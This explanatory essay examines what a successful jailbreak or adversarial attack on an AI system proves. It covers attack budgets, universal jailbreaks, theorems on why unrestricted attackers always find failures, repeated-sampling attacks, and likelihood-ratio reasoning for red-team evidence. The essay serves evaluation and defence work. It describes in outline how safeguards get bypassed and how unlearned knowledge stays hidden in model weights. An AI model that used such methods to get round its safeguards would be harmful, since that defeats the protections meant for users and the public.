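# What an adversarial failure shows when every system can be made to fail

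## Adversarial failures and the claims they are tested against

Adversarial testing of an AI system is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system do what it should not. Developers, governments and outside researchers use the results to argue about whether a system is safe enough to release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of two language models. A company had trained the first to refuse requests for help with biological misuse. A specialist from the institute spent more than seven hours on such requests before finding a new way of putting them that got the model to answer. The same team needed only ten minutes and an already public attack to break the second, another leading model released six months earlier. The institute has found failures of this sort in every system it has tested. Reporting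 only that both models failed would leave out that the first took about forty times as much expert effort to break.

### Terms

An *evaluator* is a person or body that tests a system's safety and reports the results. An *adversarial failure* is a case in which someone deliberately looking for failures gets a system to do something it should not, and an *attack* is anything they try in order to cause one. An *existence result* is a finding that at least one adversarial failure exists, with no information about how hard it was to find. Most "look what I got the model to say" posts on social media are existence results. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, complains that such posts make every model look easy to break, while some companies' papers make breaking one look very hard.

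The clearest examples come from image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label. An attacker starts with a photograph that the program labels correctly and alters it slightly until the label comes out wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write the usual restriction as D(x, x′) ≤ ε in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them, and ε the largest distance the attacker may use. Under one common choice of D, ε is the most any single pixel may change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 steps. This limit is an *attack budget*, the amount of some limited resource that the attacker may use.

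Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no measure as neat as this. A person can reword a request completely and still be asking for the same thing, so a cap on changed characters would mean little. Evaluators instead count queries, compute, money or expert hours.

Publicly available language models usually have *safeguards*, measures meant to stop misuse. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, and may also run a separate classifier that reads the conversation and blocks what looks dangerous. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Many jailbreaks unlock only one answer or one task. The more serious kind, as Davies describes it, keeps producing harmful and accurate answers through the many exchanges a harmful project would require. This is a *universal jailbreak*, a single reusable jailbreak that works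 on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking.

Studies differ on how many requests count as "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI, required success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a classifier safeguard, testers looked for one strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight target questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The same jailbreak could therefore count as universal under one study's rule but not the other's.

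A *red team* is a group of people or programs assigned to test a system by attacking it. Some red teams look for examples of bad behaviour, while others try to measure how much of it there is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats this difference as basic to interpreting their numbers. The usual number is the *attack success rate* (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that get at least one usable answer. If a red team tries ten forbidden requests a hundred times each and gets one usable answer to each request, its ASR is 1% of attempts or 100% of requests. A *judge*, which can be a person or a program, decides which answers count as usable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight judges scored identical model outputs, and the choice of judge and cutoff changed the ASR and, in one comparison, which model looked more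 robust.

A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and may change. For the image classifier, it might describe an attacker who wants any wrong label, knows everything about how the program works, and may change each pixel by at most 8. For a language model, it might describe someone who wants working instructions in biology, has an ordinary paid account, cannot see inside the model, and may type anything for forty hours.

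### Four things a reported failure can mean

When a red team reports a success, readers may take it as support for any of these statements:

1. A failure exists.
2. Someone can find it.
3. Someone can find it cheaply.
4. It happens in ordinary use.

It is easy to slide down this list without noticing, and each step down needs evidence of its own.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove that under standard cryptographic assumptions a classifier can have failures that no attacker with realistic limits on computing can find. They start from a classifier that an attacker can fool and build a related task in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The new classifier rejects an input as tampered with if the signature does not match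 the content, and otherwise uses the old classifier's label. The inputs that fooled the old classifier still exist, but to use one, the attacker must forge a signature for the altered content. An attacker with realistic limits on computing cannot do that, and so cannot raise the error rate above the low rate the old classifier already had on untouched inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature, and would fool the new classifier about as often as the old one. Garg and colleagues built the task for this purpose and left open whether anything similar could protect a practical image classifier. Their result therefore gives no reassurance about present systems, but it does show that we cannot infer that an attacker can find a failure from the fact that the failure exists.

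Even when a system can be made to fail, finding the failure may take a lot of effort or money. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SC Media reported the results of a public bounty on the model's safeguards. About 100,000 attempts, taking an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that each worked for a specific task, or roughly 500 hours for each. Other models are far cheaper to break, and the jailbreaks found for them are universal. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates a minimum cost of $14,000 for those two. That minimum applies to an attacker who searches as FAR.AI did, by combining known techniques at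 random. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, so a more capable attacker might pay less, or might find a universal jailbreak where they found none.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request as much as on the model. Davies mentions a model that the UK team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A report that gave only the ten-minute figure would mislead a reader concerned about bioweapons.

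In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Finding the trick took machine training, but using it took little effort, since human experts could learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo could be superhuman and still have this weakness because opponents who simply try to play good moves hardly ever stumble on it.

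A failure that is hard for a tester to catch can still turn up in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would encounter it about once a day. At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute found malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

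### Three kinds of safety claim

Whether a failure refutes anything depends on what someone had claimed beforehand. The most ambitious claim is that no input causes failure, and a single failure refutes it, regardless of who found it or how much effort it took. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove a restricted version, that no change smaller than ε to particular pictures alters the label. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof does not cover other pictures, which are the ones users will supply. Developers of large language models do not usually claim even that much. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, so a new jailbreak of such a model refutes a claim its developer had already rejected.

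A more modest claim is that no attacker of a given kind, with a given budget, causes a failure. This claim must specify a threat model and a numerical budget, and a failure refutes it only if the attacker kept within both. Suppose a developer claims that nobody with an ordinary account can find a universal jailbreak for biology in forty expert hours. A universal jailbreak found in an afternoon through an ordinary account would refute the claim, but one that took three hundred hours would not, and neither would a narrow jailbreak found in an afternoon. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to image classifiers, where an attack that uses a different measure of distance from the one in the defender's claim may be worth publishing but does not break the defence. They want threat models stated because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivial to falsify.

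Evidence for a budgeted claim is harder to find than evidence against it. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time, skill or access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. The bounty on Claude Fable 5 is evidence about what people like its participants can do in about the time they spent, but it is much weaker evidence about what a state intelligence service could do.

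The third claim is that failures in use occur at most at a given rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to estimate such a rate. The developer has the new model continue the openings of real past conversations, and a grader counts the misbehaviour. A single failure rarely refutes a claim of this kind. If the claimed limit is one conversation in a thousand, ten failures in 10,000 sampled conversations are consistent with it, and one failure is well below it. A single failure would cast doubt on the claim only if it came very early in the sample, since at the claimed limit the chance of seeing any failure in the first ten conversations is about 1%. A red team's jailbreak is even weaker evidence about the rate, because it was not sampled from ordinary use.

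Rates have their own weakness, because each one describes only the traffic it was estimated from. New tools, world events or a different season can change what people ask and make the estimate out of date. Small changes in wording can also matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, from 2026, describes an experiment in which rewording harmful queries changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude in some cases.

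Developers of language models seldom claim that a system cannot be made to fail, and the claims they could defend will survive most of the failures that people report. Large decisions still depend on single reports. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users under a US government order that followed a report of one jailbreak. Some reports deserve that kind of attention, but the success of the attack is not enough to tell which ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a procedure which succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which kind is being tested. The strength of such evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a test result is if the system is weak than if it is strong. If every system fails when the attacker has enough freedom, what should an evaluator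 conclude from one more failure?

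## Why an unrestricted attacker always finds a failure

Some failures are certain before anyone runs a test. An attacker who may change every pixel in a photograph of a cat can replace the cat with a dog. If success is judged only by whether the label changes, this attack succeeds, even though the classifier has made no mistake. Suppose a picture consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The straight-line distance between any two pictures is then at most √n, so an attacker whose distance limit ε is √n can turn any picture into any other. Researchers sometimes run attacks without a limit, but only to check the attack method, since one that fails even then has a fault.

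Failures at small ε are more interesting, and proofs show that some of these must exist too. Each proof rests on assumptions about the data or the model, so it applies to a real system only if those assumptions hold there.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Image classifiers that do well on clean photographs still make mistakes on grainy ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show that these ordinary mistakes imply adversarial failures nearby.

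We make noisy copies of a picture x₀ by adding to each of its n numbers an independent random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. E is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and μ is the share of noisy copies that land in E. The argument assumes that noise never changes the correct label. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

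The easiest case is a classifier with a flat boundary, where E is everything on the far side of a plane at distance t from x₀. A noisy copy lands in E only if the noise carries it more than t towards the plane. The noise in any single direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. So μ = Φ(−t/σ), which rearranges to t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the noise changes all of them, so a typical noisy copy is σ√n, or about 39, away from the original. The classifier gets 99 out of 100 of these random changes right, yet a change of length 0.23 can make it fail. Almost all of a random change lies in harmless directions, while an attacker can make the whole change in the one direction that leads straight to the plane.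 The gap is smaller for smaller pictures. In Ford and colleagues' example, which uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the typical noise has length 5.54 and the nearest error is still at 0.23.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of every shape, including those of neural networks, which are not flat. Suppose we enlarge E by adding every point within distance ε of it. Among all sets that contain a share μ of the noisy copies, the one with a flat boundary gains the least when enlarged this way. For any classifier, then, the share of noisy copies within ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). This bound reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same distance as before. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% within 0.47.

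Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little. For σ = 0.1 the formula gives these distances:

| Share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong | At least half of the copies lie within this distance of an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that even under much heavier noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the distance could exceed 5.

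The theorem measures distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean picture. Imagine a classifier that errs only on inputs more than about 39 away from x₀. Noisy copies sit at the edge of this error region, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is far from it. To see whether real classifiers look like this, Ford and colleagues tested several networks on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most pictures, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as a flat boundary would put it. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a picture labelled "miniature poodle" at distance 0.25. A search found one at 0.19, and a search for any wrong label found an "indri" at 0.024.

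They also found an exception. A network trained to resist small changes to pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did resist them, but it was less accurate on noisy pictures than an ordinary network (78% against 97% at σ = 0.3). Its boundary was not flat enough for the formula to hold. Nearby failures are therefore a logical consequence of the error rate only for noisy pictures, while for clean pictures they are a well-supported expectation about common networks.

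### How far the geometry carries over to real pictures

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data whose geometry they knew exactly, so they did not need noise. Their points lie on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They prove that if it is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most a constant times Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Gathering all the errors into a cap around one pole would make this average distance as large as possible. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and is close to most of the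 sphere.

They then trained a network on 50 million such points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. One simple network, designed to suit the problem, learned a perfect solution from an unlimited supply of training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that, after a modest amount of training, classifies almost all of the same data correctly, with or without an attack. The sphere result therefore links robustness to accuracy but does not show that either is impossible.

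For real images, the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error less tightly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that would cover 1% of MNIST digits and still lie an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits allows errors to be much further away, so something about the network or its training must account for the difference. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial failures by itself.

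Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a result that applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes. They treat pictures as points in an n-dimensional cube and assume that the classifier labels every point in it. They also assume that each class of pictures is spread out enough that its probability density never exceeds U times that of a uniform distribution. If a class's label covers at most half of the cube, the other labels cover at least half, and in a high-dimensional cube nearly every point is within a short distance of any region that large. The points further than ε from any other label have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Because the density of the class is limited, the chance that a random picture from it is safe from changes of size ε or less is at most U times that volume.

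If U = 1 and ε = 1, that chance is about 0.7%. More than 99% of the pictures in the class are either wrongly labelled already or within distance 1 of a different label, in a cube whose opposite corners are 388 apart when n is 150,528. (The exponent printed in the original theorem has a misprint, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct.)

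But U = 1 describes random static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so photographs of cats fill an extremely small part of the cube and U is very large. Shafahi and colleagues point out this way around their result and two others. A classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the cube, though an attacker could then push pictures into that region and make the classifier useless. Or the failures could exist but take too much computing to find. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) develops the first of these three ideas and shows that a robust classifier can exist when each class is concentrated in a small enough region.

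Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real photographs are concentrated in this way. They measured the volume of a box around all the pictures of a class and expressed it as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a tighter class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With values like these, Shafahi's theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial failure, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero. The estimates are rough, because the method needs about 30,000 pictures per class and the team made most of them by flipping, rotating or otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. But the volumes are so small that moderate errors in λ would hardly matter.

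So the theorem does not cover photographs, but attacks on photographs still work. The same team trained 192 networks on three collections of pictures, using each collection at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured how large a change an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared change per pixel needed against the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 in one collection and more than 20 in another.

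Having more pixels does not by itself explain this. Shafahi and colleagues prove that replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the picture, so the mean squared change would also stay the same. Measured as a total distance, the change that Malekzadeh Goradel's attacks needed grew less than threefold with picture size, while the largest possible distance between two pictures grew about sixfold, so larger pictures were easier to attack relative to their size. The team leaves open whether the cause lies in the pictures or in the design of neural networks. The distinction matters for building better classifiers, because only a flaw in the networks could be repaired.

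### A theorem about prompts

Language models also have a trivial case. An attacker who already has a dangerous text can ask a model to copy it. If the model complies, a careless judge will record a harmful answer, even though the attacker has gained nothing from it. For less trivial failures, there is no distance to use in a geometric theorem. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses the length of the prompt instead.

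They treat a model as a probability distribution over texts and write it as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

in which P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem needs three conditions:

- α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare but has not removed it.
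- The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- P₋ and P₊ remain distinguishable. When P₋ produces a text, each further sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

Under these conditions there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + η, for any tolerance η the attacker likes, and its length in sentences is

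(log 1/α + log 1/η + log 4) / β.

The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. A prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence that the text comes from P₋, and the model continues it accordingly. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about e^β. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so a short prompt is enough even when α is tiny.

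Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20 for the Llama models, a family of language models from Meta. With values of 18 and 5, and η = 0.1, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and the formula gives a prompt of 4.3 sentences, so five are enough. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the attacker would need about three more sentences. Some other defences also only lengthen the prompt the attacker needs. If the developer samples n answers and always keeps the best-behaved one, the formula gains a log n term, which adds about 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers. A fixed opening instruction to behave well does more, since the prompt length that guarantees a failure grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

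The assumption that the model is a mixture of two components is easy to accept, because one can sort the sources of its training text into two piles and treat each pile as a component. A much stronger assumption is that the bad component, P₋, stays bad after every possible prompt and never comes to resemble the good one. If a long enough conversation pulls P₋ back towards good behaviour, the theorem does not apply. Wolf and colleagues allow for a gap between the components that shrinks slowly as the text grows, but the prompt length then follows a different formula.

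Nobody can extract the two components from a real model to check them, so the estimates above come from stand-ins that Wolf and colleagues made by fine-tuning models to behave badly. When they tested agreeableness in a Llama 2 chat model, text from such a stand-in changed the model's behaviour after roughly the three sentences their fitted values predicted. This supports the mechanism for mild traits in one family of models, but it is weaker evidence about outputs such as detailed instructions in biology.

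The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and one bad sentence is far from a usable plan. Wolf and colleagues reply that one could score paragraphs instead, with different values for α and β. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) object to theories that treat models as generators of single sentences, and give a proof for longer texts. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the attacker wants to know, and a query, which is how the attacker asks for it. The attacker may change only the query. Like ε for images, this limit stops the attacker from changing the subject. They too conclude that developers cannot prevent jailbreaks, but they assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers among the model's possible outputs, which is close to the condition that α is above zero. Neither proof would therefore apply to a training method that deleted the harmful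 knowledge.

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and add protections around it, such as a separate classifier or a strict limit on prompt length. Wolf's theorem applies to the model alone and doesn't account for a classifier. It also assumes that the attacker can enter a prompt of the required length, so a strict limit could in principle protect a model whose α was small enough.

### Trying until it works

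An even simpler argument relies only on repeated tries. Suppose a model's answers are partly random, and a certain request produces a harmful answer with probability p. On average, such an answer appears once in 1/p tries. The chance of at least one in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so if p is one in a million, a million tries have a 63% chance of success and three million have a 95% chance. The attacker only needs to recognise a harmful answer. An attacker with unlimited tries will eventually succeed against any model for which p is not zero.

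The weakness is in the words "without limit". If a model gives the required word a probability of one in a thousand at each step of a particular 100-word answer, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. An attacker who had made a billion tries every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. The failure is mathematically possible, but no one will ever see it through repeated tries. An attacker might find a different prompt that makes the answer likely, but then the difficulty is finding that prompt.

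### Existing and being findable

Cryptographers met the same problem in a purer form. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, which people use as a fingerprint of the text. There are more texts than codes, so at least two texts must share a code. Such a pair is called a collision. A hash function is good if nobody can find a collision. This can't be defined as the absence of any fast program that outputs a collision, because a collision exists, and so does a very short program that just prints it. The only trouble, Rogaway (2006) writes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, is "that us humans might be unable to write it down".

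A cryptography blog post, *A footnote on collision-resistance*, applies this to SHA-512, a widely used hash function whose codes are 512 bits long. A program that breaks it exists, and calling SHA-512 collision-resistant means that, as far as anyone knows, no human being has that program. Theorists usually avoid the difficulty by defining a family of hash functions, with a key that picks one of them, because a short program cannot contain a ready-made collision for every key. Rogaway proposes keeping the single function and changing the form of the theorems. The theorist gives an explicit procedure that turns any successful attack on a larger system into a collision, instead of claiming that no attack exists. Anyone who broke the system could then produce a collision, which nobody has managed to do before.

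A jailbreak is also a piece of text, and a program that prints it is as short as the program that prints a collision. Any model that has a jailbreak therefore has a fast attack, whether or not anyone could discover it. The comparison should not comfort developers too much, because people have searched for SHA-512 collisions without success but find jailbreaks in language models all the time. Still, as in practical cryptography, a useful claim about security has to address what attackers can find and how much effort that takes.

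None of the existence theorems gives that cost. The Gaussian result gives the distance to an error but not how to reach it. Finding a neural network's nearest error is computationally intractable in general, although standard search methods often find a nearby one quickly. Wolf's formula gives the length of a prompt but not the effort needed to find it. A five-sentence prompt might contain 100 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of that length. The proof picks out the right ones by drawing on the bad component directly. An outside attacker cannot do this, and only a test can measure how well a substitute works. A buyer could not have predicted from the theorem that FAR.AI would find Grok 4.5 so much cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5.

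## Deciding whether a failure is evidence

A failure is evidence of weakness only to the extent that a weak system was more likely to fail that way than a strong one. Kaur showed the extreme case, in which an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models is worthless as evidence.

### The likelihood ratio and severity

The likelihood ratio expresses this rule as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the system is weak) / P(result, if the system is strong)

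If the ratio is 10, a weak system would produce the result ten times as often as a strong one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence that the system is strong.

How likely the system is to be weak also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest when written with odds:

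odds after the test = likelihood ratio × odds before the test

Suppose one in five systems of this type is weak, so the odds that a given system is weak are 1 to 4 before the test. If the failure is 10 times as likely in a weak system as in one that isn't weak, seeing it raises those odds to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. If the failure is equally likely in both, the probability stays at 20%, however alarming the failure looks.

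The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, reaches a similar rule without using prior odds. Under her severity requirement, a result supports a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. *Severity* is the probability of that less favorable result. An attack that breaks every model gives the claim "this model is weak" a severity of zero, because the attack would have broken the model even if it weren't weak.

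### A worked example

Suppose a red team attacks a system that is either weak or strong. The time to the first failure follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finding a failure in the next minute stays the same however long the team has tried without finding one. For illustration, suppose the average time is 1 hour for a weak system and 40 hours for a strong one. The chance that the team finds a failure within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t) for a weak system and 1 − e^(−t/40) for a strong one.

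After one hour these chances are 63.2% and 2.5%, so finding a failure favours "weak" by about 26 to 1. The chances of finding nothing are 36.8% and 97.5%, so an hour without a failure favours "strong" by only 2.7 to 1. The same calculation for other lengths of test gives:

| Length of test | The team found a failure | The team found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37 to 1 for "weak" | 1.2 to 1 for "strong" |
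| 1 hour | 26 to 1 for "weak" | 2.7 to 1 for "strong" |
| 7 hours | 6 to 1 for "weak" | 920 to 1 for "strong" |
| 40 hours | 1.6 to 1 for "weak" | about 10¹⁷ to 1 for "strong" |
| 400 hours | 1 to 1 | about 10¹⁶⁹ to 1 for "strong" |

A failure in a short test, such as one lasting ten minutes, is strong evidence that a system is weak, but surviving the test is little evidence that it is strong, since 85% of weak systems would survive too. Finding a failure in a 400-hour test is worthless as evidence, because the team would almost certainly find one in either kind of system. Measuring severity leads to the same conclusion. When the team finds a failure, the severity with which the claim "this system is weak" passes the test is the chance that a strong system would have survived, which is 97.5% for a one-hour test and 0.005% for a 400-hour test.

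The team can learn more by recording when the failure came. The ratio then compares how probable a first failure at time t is for each kind of system:

e^(−t) / (e^(−t/40) / 40) = 40e^(−0.975t)

A failure at ten minutes favours "weak" by 34 to 1, while one at seven hours favours "strong" by 23 to 1. A failure at about 3 hours 47 minutes favours neither. Two accurate reports of the same test can therefore support opposite conclusions. An evaluator who started at 20% and learns only that the system failed within seven hours should raise the probability of "weak" to 61%. If the evaluator also learns that the failure came right at the end, the probability should drop to about 1%, because a weak system would almost always have failed much sooner.

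Real red teams are less regular than this because they often try their best ideas first and learn as they go. Nobody knows the two averages beforehand either, so an evaluator has to work from measured times to jailbreak. Any real ratio will therefore be much rougher than the ones above.

The bottom right corner of the table also needs care. If the team finds nothing in 400 hours, the ratio favours "strong" by an enormous factor, but a strong system had only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long, so the result fits neither hypothesis well. Mayo warns that a likelihood ratio can strongly favour a poorly tested claim simply because the rival claim is worse. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives "90% of swans are white" unlimited support against that rival, but it hardly tests the figure of 90%. The evaluator should therefore consider explanations outside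 the original pair. The system may be far stronger than "strong", or the red team may be incompetent or using a broken tool. Having the same team attack a system known to be weak would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Running the attack on other systems

The example assumed both probabilities. The most direct way to estimate them is to run the same attack, with the same effort, on systems whose strength the evaluator knows from other evidence. Classing a system as strong because this attack failed on it would be circular. A developer can avoid this problem by attacking one model twice, once with its safeguards on and once with them off.

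A handful of comparison systems gives only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack breaks the new model but none of ten strong systems. The attack's true success rate against strong systems could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Even if the attack always works on weak systems, the evaluator can be confident only that it is at least about four times as likely to break a weak system as a strong one.

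Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, they grade each model by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by the rate of one fixed reference model. A model with at least three times the reference rate gets the grade "Poor", and one with between half and one and a half times that rate gets "Good". Their automatic judge makes many mistakes, so the raw rates are unreliable, but mistakes that affect all models equally partly cancel out in the ratio.

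A judge's mistakes do not cancel out in a comparison if they affect some systems more than others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks on each of two systems actually succeed 50% of the time. The judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly, but its mistakes are more often false "harmful" labels for one system and false "harmless" labels for the other. The reported success rates are therefore 60% and 46%. An evaluator should check the judge's errors separately for each system before trusting a comparison.

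### Sending the request without the attack

An attack may not have caused the unsafe answer that followed it. Maple and colleagues checked this by sending 264 harmful requests to every model in plain words, then again with jailbreaks applied. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of those with jailbreaks. The first rate is more than half the second, so someone who saw only the second would overestimate the effect of the jailbreaks.

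The change in the unsafe rate under attack varied greatly by subject. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% (3 of 192 answers) to 16.67%. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreak and refused, failed to understand the disguised request, or given harmful answers in a form the judge could not read. Maple and colleagues could not tell which, so a low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that a model is robust.

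The plain request should also get as many tries as the attack did. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks reported that the best one succeeded on 88% of requests against the older model Llama 2 7B Chat, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. Plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, but each had only one try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83% of the plain requests succeeded at least once when each was sent 50 times with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% may mean nothing. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, which is worse than repeating the plain request.

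Some of those "harmful" requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that, of ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that gives an answer no rule forbids has not failed, whatever method the attacker used.

### Checking where the content came from

Asking a model to copy a dangerous text is a trivial attack, but something similar happens in real tests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that its judge counted some answers as harmful when they only restated the request, so the study excluded answers that differed from the request by eight words or fewer.

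A better solution is to design the test so that the attacker cannot supply the answer. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) does this for "unlearning", which is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. An attacker could retrain the model on the missing facts, but this would work whether the model had lost the facts or was hiding them, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

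Deeb and Roger instead used facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. For every unlearning method they tried, the model scored at least 88% as high on those remaining facts as a model given the same retraining but no unlearning. A model that had lost the facts should have done no better than guessing. A successful unlearning method would have been very unlikely to fail this way, so the result is good evidence that these methods mostly hide knowledge.

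### Asking how many attempts went unreported

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one family of attacks on 100 harmful requests in 36 different configurations. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of the requests, but the average was about 16%. Reporting only the best rate would exaggerate the typical result fivefold. It would also understate what a persistent attacker could do, since every request succeeded in at least one configuration. The paper calls for researchers to report all the configurations they tried, with the best rate, the average rate and the share of requests that succeeded in at least one configuration.

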